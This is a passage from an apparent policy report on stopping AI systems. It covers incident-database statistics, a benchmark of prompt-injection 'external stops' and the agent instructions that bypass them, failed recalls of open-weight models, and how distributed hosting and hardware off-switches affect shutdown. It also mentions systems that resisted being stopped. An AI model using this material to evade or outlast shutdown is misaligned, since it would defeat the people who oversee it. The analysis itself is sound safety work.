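The legal share is much more sensitive to classification, because it depends on how deepfakes are coded. Under Perez's rule, harms from AI-generated content spread through online platforms count as legal gaps, because victims mainly lacked a duty on somebody to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases, Codex in 322, and both in 249. Reclassifying only those 249 as technical would cut the legal share from 80% to 41%. When Perez reclassified only the 78 cases in which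 the rule had settled a disagreement, the share fell to 68%. He acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on how these harms are classified, and that reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible.

Deepfakes fit awkwardly into any study of stopping AI systems, because shutting down the model that produced a fake video does not take the video out of circulation. Someone who wants the video gone may not care whether the model keeps running.

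### More autonomous systems were stopped more often

The stop rate rose with autonomy, from 18% for non-agentic systems to 23% for those that help a person decide and 32% for agentic ones. The pattern held after Perez accounted for the type of harm. At first sight, this suggests agents are easier to stop than simple tools.

There are other explanations. A driverless car has an operator who can recall the fleet and often a regulator who can suspend a permit, while a biased scoring program may have neither. People may also be quicker to stop a machine that moves by itself. Perez says the evidence cannot separate caution about autonomous machines from the greater danger they may pose. His labels for autonomy were also among the least reliable in the study, even after he reviewed the disputed ones.

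Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that in some way resisted being stopped. A Cruise car pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it in 2025. Such cases are rare in the public record up to May 2026, but that record contains few software agents, so it is weak evidence about how agents with more access would behave.

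### Why 80% is not a probability of failure on demand

Researchers calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) by dividing the number of failed stops by the number of times a stop was needed. An incident database has neither number. It leaves out most cases where a stop worked and nobody was hurt.

The size of this effect depends on how much less likely a successful stop is to be reported. Let p be the true PFD and let k be the chance that a successful stop enters the database, relative to a failed one. The share of recorded cases without a stop is then

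s = p / (p + (1 − p)k)

If successes and failures are equally likely to be recorded, k is 1 and a share of 80% means a PFD of 80%. If successes are a tenth as likely to be recorded, the same share means a PFD of about 29%, and if they are a hundredth as likely, about 4%. Nobody knows k. The database accepts near misses, so it contains some successful stops, but it does not label them consistently enough for them to be counted.

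Even this calculation counts every recorded incident as a failed or successful attempt to stop something, though in many of them nobody tried. In others, such as the Tesla crash, the harm was over almost as soon as it began. In the COMPAS case, people disagreed about whether the system should be stopped at all.

Besides leaving out many stops that came in time, the 20% stop rate includes some that came far too late. In 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes, and Perez counts this as a stop. An engineer calculating a PFD would count a shutdown that came after the accident as a failure.

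### Stopping an agent from outside

Lee and Park set out to build an external stop, a kind of technical stop that many agents lack. An external stop is content that somebody places in an agent's surroundings to make it halt, such as web page text that human visitors cannot see. A website's owner can use one without controlling the model, its host or the program that runs the agent. Hugging Face had no such control when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

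The technique is a defensive use of prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in material that a model will read. Here defenders plant text meant to make the model treat its task as forbidden, so that its safety training leads it to refuse.

The first version of the work appeared in November 2025, and a later version introduced KillBench, a benchmark of 550 harmful and 250 harmless tasks. Of the harmful tasks, 300 involve collecting personal data, writing divisive posts or scanning websites for weaknesses. The other 250 come from SafeArena, an existing collection, and cover more serious misuse, including cybercrime and harassment. Lee and Park ran the tasks on agents built from Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, two open-weight models (Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6), and an "uncensored" version of Qwen that almost never refused a task unprompted.

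The researchers compared four kinds of text. One imitated a message from the agent's own control system, another was a legal warning, and a third was a string of near-gibberish that an algorithm had generated to provoke refusals. They produced the fourth with their own method, AutoGuard. One model writes candidate texts, a second judges whether agents refuse after reading them, and an algorithm repeatedly tests the candidates on different agents to find the one that most reliably makes them refuse.

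A stop counted as a success only if the agent halted no later than one step after the text first appeared and did not go back to work. Excluding tasks that agents refused before they saw any text, AutoGuard succeeded in 47% of cases on average, the imitation control message in 46%, the legal warning in 23% and the gibberish in 4%.

These averages conceal very large differences between models and between ways of setting up the agent. The AutoGuard results were:

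| Model | Standard agent | Agent that also uses images | Agent with instructions designed as a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 91% | 19% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74% | 98% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 48% | 65% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 | 22% | 26% | 1% |

The last column matters most for security because an attacker who can change the agent's standing instructions can defeat most of these stops without access to the model's weights. The figure for the imitation control message fell even more, from 97% to 20% on GPT-5.2.

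The stops also tended to work less well on the more serious tasks. AutoGuard halted the uncensored model in 39% of all tasks, but in only 14% of cybercrime tasks, 8% of illegal-activity tasks and 2% of harassment tasks. In an earlier version of the work, Lee and Park developed AutoGuard on the three milder kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap.

Text designed to stop one model can work much less well on another. Under the same conditions, the gibberish text halted 14% of runs on the model the algorithm had computed it for and 3% on another. A website owner has no way of knowing which model a visiting agent uses.

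An attacker could also have a second model remove suspicious text before the agent reads the page. When Lee and Park tried this in an earlier version, AutoGuard's success fell sharply, but the agent became about three times slower and 32% more expensive to run. They regard the extra cost as a barrier to large-scale misuse, though it would hardly matter to an attacker with one valuable target.

### False stops

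Agents completed about 79% of KillBench's harmless tasks without any stop text, but between 0.8% and 48% with it. An earlier version of the work had reported a negligible effect on harmless tasks, which was one of the method's main attractions, but the newer and larger test contradicted that finding.

This result is unsurprising because the AutoGuard text instructs an agent to refuse whatever task it has been given. It halts an agent comparing prices as readily as one stealing addresses, so an online shop that used it would turn away customers who shop through agents. It might still suit pages that no legitimate agent has any reason to open.

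Developers train agents to distrust instructions they find on web pages, because criminals use such instructions to hijack agents. External stops use the same technique, so this training also makes them more likely to fail. In an earlier version of their paper, Lee and Park tested AutoGuard on OpenAI's commercial ChatGPT agent with three kinds of harmful task. It worked in four of ten trials for the first kind, two of ten for the second and one of ten for the third. The agent often treated the text as an attack, paused and asked its user whether to continue, and a malicious user could say yes. As agents get better at resisting hijackers, they will probably also become harder for strangers to stop.

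*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down for an impostor who had copied its owner's display name. The agent refused the impostor's orders in a shared channel, where the account number did not match the owner's, but obeyed them in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier attempt.

Perez proposes that the system should authenticate every stop command and that the mechanism for carrying it out should not depend on the agent. An external stop meets neither condition, since anyone who can edit a page can plant the text, and the stop works only if the agent's own model follows it.

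### What a count and a test can say about real deployments

The KillBench results are closer to a probability of failure on demand than the incident figures are, because Lee and Park know how many times each stop was needed. The average success rate of 47% means a failure rate of 53%, which is far too high for even the lowest safety integrity level. The best result in the table, 98%, means a failure rate of about 2%, which would fall within the range for level 1 if it held in real use.

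It probably would not, because the benchmark covers only the last part of the stop function. In the experiment, nobody had to notice an intruder or decide to act, and the text was already where the agent would read it. If a real agent came across the text on only half of its visits, a success rate of 83% would drop to about 42%. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the agent stays stopped, and an operator can start another run after a halt, perhaps with a different model.

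Incident reports include companies that hesitated, courts that declined to act and regulators that lacked the necessary powers. None of these can arise in the benchmark, which tests one agent on one web page. But it is often debatable whether a stop was missing or was available but unused, and this was the main source of disagreement between Perez's two models. Judging whether an agent has refused is much easier. Lee and Park also used a language model as judge, and it agreed with a human annotator on a sample of 100 steps with a kappa of 0.88.

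Predicting how often an external stop would work in practice also requires knowing what share of malicious agents carry bypass instructions. AutoGuard would halt about 51% of malicious agents built on GPT-5.2 if half of them carried such instructions. Even a correct estimate would soon be out of date if websites widely adopted AutoGuard, because attackers would then have a reason to add the instructions.

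## Open weights: what keeps running after a model is withdrawn

One of the models that Lee and Park tried to halt was an "uncensored" version of Qwen, which almost never refused a task. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind Qwen, had published the model's weights, and somebody else altered them to make this version. It would keep running even if Alibaba closed its own service.

### Why publication is hard to reverse

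Weights are numbers in ordinary computer files, so a copy works as well as the original. Anyone who has saved the files can disconnect the computer from the internet and still run the model. The download page for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a leading open-weight model, lists a command that starts the model on the user's own machine. The user's requests then go to "localhost", the address a computer uses for itself, so the developer never receives them and cannot refuse them.

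Users can also retrain a model on new examples or compress it by storing each number less precisely, which makes it somewhat less accurate but lets it run on cheaper hardware. A regulator could search for copies by comparing the digital fingerprints of files, but this would miss modified copies because changing a single number changes the fingerprint. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

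A complete recall would require every holder to delete every copy, because the model could be redistributed from a single surviving one. Suppose each holder would delete all their copies with 99% probability, independently of the others. With 100 holders, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 holders, it is about 1 in 23,000.

### One model in numbers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, which Moonshot published in compressed form. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on one two-terabyte drive, and anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download them in about three and a half hours.

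Running the model is much harder than storing it. The Dell edition of the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists one compatible Dell server, the XE9780 with Nvidia's B300 chips. It holds eight of these chips, which together have a little over two terabytes of memory. Few individuals could afford to buy such a server, but renting eight chips at an illustrative price of $5 per chip per hour would cost $40 an hour, or less than $1,000 a day.

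Downloads of an earlier model in the same family give a rough idea of how many copies may exist. In April 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* page showed 5.35 million downloads of the model, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. The counter records requests for files, so it counts repeated downloads by the same company but misses copies that people share by other routes. Even if only one download in a thousand resulted in a copy that somebody kept, more than 5,000 copies would exist.

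### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. A week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the files on to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported at the time that the model was easy to get from several torrents.

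The programmer Shawn Presser, known on GitHub as shawwn, noticed that the leaker had left a working personal download link from Meta among the files. He published a script that used the link to fetch all four sizes of the model, 235 gigabytes in total, in under two hours. Meta cut off the link a couple of hours after the script appeared, but Presser already had the files, so he stored them with another company and pointed the script there. Within two days of the leak, one user had the largest version running on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour.

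On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies. Two weeks later, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's script, adding that most copies of his project also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. By then the torrent had been circulating for 17 days. Presser's page later returned to GitHub, and at least one copy of it is on a private server outside GitHub's control. If a user formally disputes a takedown, GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner takes legal action, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

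### Microsoft's WizardLM-2, 2024, and VibeVoice, 2025

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it within hours. The team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for offensive or harmful output, according to Android Authority. By then, several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

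OctoAI, a commercial host, had also put WizardLM-2 online and continued to offer it. The company ran the missing toxicity test itself and published the outcome in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. About five weeks after the withdrawal, somebody released a version of the smallest model with weights altered to make it refuse less. Another hosting company, Featherless AI, was still offering that version in June 2026 as *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024). If Microsoft had completed its test and the original had passed, users would have learned little from the result about the altered copy.

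VibeVoice generates up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Microsoft (2025) published it on 25 August and removed the code on 5 September, after finding that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft also withdrew the weights of the largest version but kept a smaller one available. In 2026 Microsoft's official collection, *VibeVoice*, still listed the smaller version, with 35,100 downloads.

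Volunteers had saved the large version by 4 September, and a mirror called *vibevoice-models* was still offering it in May 2026. Volunteers also made VibeVoice more capable after Microsoft withdrew it. On 6 September, the day after Microsoft removed the code, they announced that training code was on its way, and users can now adapt the model to a new voice.

According to the mirror's page, the saved weights still add an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark to recordings. Microsoft also logged requests to look for patterns of abuse, but it cannot do that for a copy on somebody else's computer.

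| Model | Officially available | Unofficial copies | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | To approved researchers only, from 24 February 2023 | After one week | Download script back on GitHub, with a copy elsewhere |
| WizardLM-2 | A few hours in April 2024 | Within hours | Altered version on a commercial host in June 2026 |
| VibeVoice, largest version | Less than two weeks in August and September 2025 | By 4 September 2025 | Mirror online in May 2026 |

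All three recalls failed to remove the model, though they probably discouraged people who were merely curious. These models were well known, so many people wanted to save them. An obscure model could disappear after a recall without anyone noticing, so these failures don't prove that every recall fails.

Microsoft had little legal basis for demanding that others delete its models, because it had released them under the Apache and MIT licences, which let anyone copy and redistribute the files. Meta was in a stronger position because it had never given the public permission to copy LLaMA, so it could claim infringement.

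### How quickly open models catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the full lag may be longer.

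In these figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro has a higher overall score than Fable 5, which the US government ordered shut down in June as a threat to national security. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 came out and less than five months after the order. Anyone could then download the model, and no government can order every copy of it shut down.

Open models lag further behind in cybersecurity than they do overall, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's better overall score does not mean it is better at hacking, the skill that worried officials in June. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026. If that gap holds, an open model will match Fable 5's hacking skills between early December 2026 and early January 2027. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open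 Weight Models on Cyber?* used different tests and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Open models can already do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

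### American companies and Chinese models

The Republican chairs of two US House committees began investigating the use of Chinese models in April 2026. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In a July letter to DoorDash, they acknowledged that Chinese models can perform competitively, cost less and allow more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

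*Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) describes an investigation into Chinese models that American companies build into consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive data. The April announcement called Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions to build on such models a threat to critical infrastructure. The chairs' examples show that well-known companies use Chinese models, but not what share of American companies do.

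Who could stop the models depends partly on how each company uses them. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Cursor built its Composer 2 product on Moonshot's Kimi. An order that named only Kimi might therefore miss Composer 2. The article also reports that Airbnb told investigators it ran a limited number of Chinese models, only through approved American service providers. An order to those providers would cut off Airbnb's use.

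### What authorities can still stop

Many people use open models without downloading them, by sending requests to a host as they would for a closed model. One host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*. Ordering a few hosts like this to stop serving a model could end much of its ordinary use within hours.

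| Measure | Users it reaches | Users it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Order large hosts to stop serving the model | Most people and businesses that use it through an API | Anyone with a saved copy; customers of hosts abroad |
| Remove the files from download hubs | New users; programs that fetch the files each time they start | Anyone with a saved copy; users of torrents and foreign hubs |
| End official updates | Businesses that need fixes and support, over months | Users content with the current version; volunteers who maintain their own |
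| Ban business use | Companies that answer to auditors, customers and courts | Criminals; users abroad; companies unaware that a product contains the model |
| Restrict access to large amounts of compute | People who would have to rent chips for the largest models | Owners of suitable hardware; users of small models |

A measure that cuts off most of a model's users can prevent a much smaller share of the harm. Malicious users have more reason than others to run their own copies, because hosts can monitor and ban their customers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has 10,000 users, of whom 9,500 go through large hosts and 500 run their own copies. Of the 20 users who are malicious, 15 run their own copies. If every host stopped serving the model, 95% of all users would lose access, but only 25% of the malicious ones would.

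This matters less when the danger comes from the model's own mistakes. If a model gives wrong drug doses, for example, the people at risk are mostly ordinary users, who have no wish to evade a recall. Orders to the hosts and a public warning could then prevent most of the harm.

Restricting compute could stop some malicious users from running their copies, since weights are useless without chips. This works best against models as large as Kimi K3. The smallest WizardLM-2 model has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 7 gigabytes at one byte each, so it fits on a gaming computer. Cloud companies also can't always tell which model a customer is running on rented chips, and people can split one model across many computers.

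Developers of open-weight models have the same difficulty when they want to repair a model instead of stopping it. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic's new classifier covered every user because every request went through servers that enforced it. Moonshot can publish a corrected Kimi, but it can't make anyone replace the old version.

### The case for a model nobody can switch off

AISI describes the danger from open weights as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI also recognises the benefits for users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model, save money and build on something that no supplier can change or shut down.

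The events of 2026 support the last of these points. Businesses that ran an open model on their own servers could keep working when Fable 5 went offline in June. If the government's order to withdraw Fable 5 was a mistake, open weights would have protected these businesses from it. In July, Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after hosted models had blocked its requests. Outlook India reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to China's leading models. Such limits would not affect a company that had already saved the weights.

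Many uses also carry little risk, whoever controls the model. When a company sorts invoices with a small open model, nobody needs an emergency stop beyond the company's ability to turn off its own server. The service is more reliable because outsiders can't withdraw the model.

Presser argued more broadly in 2023 that LLaMA would do no serious harm. He noted that people had given similar warnings four years earlier about a much smaller model that nobody worried about any more. The surviving copies of LLaMA are nearly harmless today because far stronger models are freely available. But Presser also expected that releasing models this way might become dangerous within ten years. His being right about LLaMA is little evidence about the danger of a model that can write working attacks on a browser, and a developer that misjudges that danger can't undo the release.

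### Withholding, staging and licensing

A developer that keeps its weights private can stop its own model. For the world as a whole, this mostly delays the open release of similar capabilities, since other companies' open models have been reaching the same level within months. Defenders can still use those months to fix software vulnerabilities found with the closed model, before attackers get an open model with the same skills.

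In a staged release, the developer hosts a model before publishing its weights, which leaves time to reconsider. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model as a hosted service on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November. During those 11 days Moonshot could have withdrawn the model completely. A similar delay would have given Microsoft time to run the toxicity test it had forgotten for WizardLM-2. It might also have helped with VibeVoice, where Microsoft acted on misuse 11 days after release, though people might have behaved differently on a service that logged their requests. Staging helps only if somebody looks for problems during the delay and the developer is willing to cancel the release of the weights, despite the pressure to keep to an announced date.

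Moonshot also tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it, by removing cybersecurity material from part of its training. PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing attacks fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. Its failure rate doubled, but it still succeeded most of the time. Someone with enough data and computing power could also train some of the missing skill back in.

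A licence restrains people who expect it to be enforced. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) gives anyone who obtains a copy free permission to use the model. A developer could instead require users to stop using the model after a safety recall. Large companies would probably comply because their lawyers and customers would insist on it, and the developer would have a legal basis for the recall, which Microsoft lacked. Criminals would ignore the clause, and a court in one country may be unable to enforce it in another.

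None of these precautions helps if somebody steals the weights. Meta had withheld LLaMA, restricted its licence and chosen who could have it, but it lost control of the files within a week. If a thief had copied Fable 5's weights before Anthropic shut down its own service on the night of 12 June, the stolen copy could have kept running.

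## Models run by several parties: clouds, private installations and distributed inference

A closed model can also run on computers its developer doesn't control, if the developer has placed it there for customers. Anthropic has offered Claude through its own service, cloud companies and contractors to the US military. Each such arrangement adds an organisation that has to act before every copy stops.

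### Closed models on several clouds

When a developer withdraws a model, staff at each cloud company have to carry out the withdrawal, as AWS did with Fable 5. Customers can also block a model themselves. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how federal agencies did so after President Trump ordered them to stop using Claude. The General Services Administration announced that USAi, a platform for other agencies, would suspend all of Anthropic's models, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The agencies didn't need Anthropic's help, but each block covered only the users of that platform or network.

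Cloud companies already have the necessary controls. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware by how close they are to use. Suspending accounts, limiting access to chips and refusing to deploy unlicensed models were in the most ready class. Their main weakness is that a customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules. These controls also don't reach machines on a customer's own premises.

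The more parties host a model, the more likely it is that at least one will miss a shutdown deadline. Suppose a developer and four cloud companies each have a 95% chance of withdrawing a model on time, independently of one another. The chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

A contract can require a host to act on a developer's request within a certain time, but the developer still depends on the host to disconnect the server. Anthropic's contracts with the platforms that served the Defense Department already contained the limits on weapons and surveillance that the department later wanted removed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model. A suspension clause would have the same weakness if a host disputed it or acted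 slowly.

Refusing new requests may also leave accepted work running. Suppose the insurer sends 50,000 claims to a cloud company for overnight processing, and the developer withdraws the model at midnight. If the cloud company checks permission only when a job arrives, it will still process the remaining claims. To stop them, it has to check again as each part of the job starts, or cancel the queue.

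Chips reserved for one customer may have a separate address, so blocking the shared service could leave them accessible. The host also has to decide whether to refund the customer or load another model onto the chips.

Stored answers can outlast the model too. If the insurer's application saves common answers to reduce costs, staff could keep receiving the withdrawn model's advice until someone deletes those answers. Hosts often also store intermediate calculations for text the model has already read, but these matter much less because they produce nothing without the model.

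### Claude inside military systems

The Defense Department has used special versions of Anthropic's Claude, called Claude Gov, on partner companies' platforms since March 2025. After the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, whether the company could switch these versions off became an issue in court.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's case in a four-page memo on 2 March 2026. He argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during military operations. He also warned that the department would be relying on a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

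Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. Once it had given the model to the department or its main contractor, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The installed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the department and cloud companies test before approving. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or the scores.

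The government gradually gave up most of its claim. At a hearing in March, its lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate future updates, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. But the government conceded that it had no evidence the company could update the model without the department's consent, and said an audit was under way. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April the company told a federal appeals court it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed. On 27 August, the California judge found it undisputed that Anthropic lacked backdoor access, and ruled for the company on most of its claims.

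A month later, Anthropic lost a parallel case over a different supply-chain law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had said in May that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

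Anthropic can't use those restrictions to shut a model down remotely. Training puts a tendency to refuse into the weights, so the model can refuse a task even on a computer with no outside connection, but Anthropic can't turn that tendency on or off after delivery. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

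Anthropic had an interest in denying that it had a switch, and much of the evidence came from its own staff. But the government controlled the systems, had good reason to look for a switch and produced no evidence of one. The finding that there was no switch is therefore fairly strong for these installations. It doesn't extend to other companies' models, because a vendor could keep a remote maintenance connection or sell software that stops when its licence expires.

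Anthropic's lack of access to the installed copies of Claude Gov reassured the court, but it also removes a safeguard. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in the model, it could warn the department and offer a replacement, but only the department and its contractors could stop the installed copies. Anthropic would also be less likely to discover a flaw that appeared only in military use, because it can't see the prompts or the risk scores.

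That arrangement works only if the customer wants to stop. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a later study of controls on running models, found that 15 of 20 possible measures use technology already in commercial production. None was adequate against a highly capable state that deployed a model and did not cooperate.

An air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, is even harder to reach. The vendor can't send it a command, but could require the customer to install a new licence file every month to keep the system running. The customer might reject that condition, since the system would stop needlessly if a file arrived late or the vendor went bankrupt. And if ordinary software checks the licence, the customer's engineers may be able to remove the check.

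### How distributed inference works

In these installations, one organisation at least controls each complete copy. In distributed inference, several parties run one copy together. A language model processes text in a fixed sequence of calculations called layers, so different computers can each hold some of the layers. A typical system works like this:

1. The organisers divide the layers into consecutive stages.
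2. Each participating computer downloads the weights for one or more stages and lists them in a shared directory.
3. A user's program chooses one computer for each stage and sends the first one the request.
4. Each computer runs its layers and passes the result to the next, until the last stage yields one new token.
5. The program repeats the process for every further token.
6. If a computer leaves, the program finds another with the same layers and sends it the data it needs to catch up.

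Petals, a research project that began in 2022, let volunteers run models this way on consumer graphics cards. Its developers reported about one token per second for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They later reached about six tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

Much of the delay in distributed inference comes from sending data between computers. If each token passes through ten stages that take 50 milliseconds each, including data transfer, it takes half a second to generate. An answer of 300 tokens would take two and a half minutes. Most businesses would rather pay for a data centre, but someone trying to avoid a shutdown might accept the wait.

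Developers are also learning to train models on scattered machines, though training usually requires the machines to exchange more data than inference does. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### Breaking the chain

Suppose a model is split into ten stages, each with three independent hosts that can run it, for 30 hosts in all. The service keeps running if any one host is removed, because two others can do the same work, but it stops if all three hosts of one stage are removed, even though the other 27 are still running.

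The number of hosts removed is therefore a poor measure of a shutdown's success. If an authority removed two hosts from every stage, 20 in total, the service would continue, though more slowly. An authority that knew which host held which stage could stop the service by removing only the three that held any one stage. If it picked three hosts at random, it would remove a complete stage about once in 400 attempts.

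If each host has the same independent chance q of being offline, the probability that the service survives is

(1 − q³)¹⁰

If each host in the chain has a 10% chance of failing, the service survives 99% of the time, but if that chance rises to 50%, it survives about 26% of the time.

A model split across 30 machines is in one respect easier to stop than 30 complete copies, because an authority would have to find every copy.

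The stop may not last, however, because a remaining host can download the missing stage and take over. At half a byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes, so one of ten equal stages is 3.5 gigabytes. Downloading it at 100 megabits per second would take about five minutes.

To keep the service off, an authority would have to act on something that all the hosts share. Removing the weights from download sites would stop replacement hosts from joining, unless someone had saved a copy. Shutting down a central directory would stop users from finding hosts, although sessions already under way might continue. Petals spreads its directory across the participating computers, but a newcomer still needs the address of at least one of them to join.

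Payment is another weak point if the network rents its machines. Owners who stop being paid have little reason to stay, so freezing the payment system could empty a commercial network over several days, though it would not affect volunteers.

### Cutting power and connections

Authorities could also act on the hardware, whoever runs the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 35 measures that could support a halt to dangerous AI. They include tracking chips, inspecting data centres, securing model weights and protecting whistleblowers. The researchers judged that 15 of the measures, including restrictions at the data-centre level, faced no technological hurdles. Another 12 needed significant effort, and eight, including restrictions built into chips, had no working prototypes.

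The main ways of stopping the hardware differ in what they reach and what else they stop:

| Measure | Readiness | Reach over chips already sold | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend cloud accounts | In use | Chips in clouds that cooperate | The suspended customers' other work |
| Disconnect selected servers | Available | Any servers that staff or inspectors can reach | Other customers on those servers |
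| Cut power to a data centre | Available | Every chip at the site | All other computing at the site |
| Cut network connections | Available | Chips behind the connection, which keep running | Other services that use the connection |
| Licences in chip firmware | Proposed for existing chips | Suitable chips that receive the update | Everyone who uses an unlicensed chip |
| Off-switches built into chips | Years away | None | Everyone who uses an unlicensed chip |
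| Cut power to a region | Unproven against a widely spread AI | Machines in the area without backup power | Hospitals, homes and most other services |

Cutting power to a data centre means disconnecting both the main and backup supplies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outsiders could check the shutdown by measuring the site's power draw, or possibly by thermal imaging. It recommends housing AI chips separately from other important computing. Operators could then turn off the chips without also stopping a hospital's records system, for example.

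Cutting the network is gentler because staff can still inspect the machines, and it can keep an agent from doing further harm elsewhere. But the machines keep running, as they did in Facebook's outage, so a disconnected agent could still damage local files.

All of these measures require someone to know where the model is running. *Technical Requirements* suggests tracing a runaway AI through its internet address, but warns that this could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". If copies had spread to personal computers, the remaining options it lists for study include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and attacking the computers with cyber weapons. The paper says it is unclear whether any such shutdown is technically feasible.

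A blackout would be an unreliable and indiscriminate way to shut down even the small network described above. If each of the 30 hosts had an independent one-in-three chance of being in the affected area, the service would survive about 69% of the time. A laptop with a charged battery would also keep running for a while. Everyone else in the area would lose power whether or not the service stopped.

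### Off-switches inside chips

A switch inside the chip could work even if nobody knew where the chip was. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each AI chip. Each circuit would control a simple but essential operation, such as directing data from one part of the chip to another.

To keep working, a circuit on a chip generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser returns a digitally signed licence valid only for that number. The licence adds to the circuit's allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

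Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. Like the keep-alive signal Nitzberg described, it works by withholding permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is offline and in an unknown place.

Having many circuits makes tampering difficult, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the nearby logic. Ten thousand circuits would use only about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100 chip.

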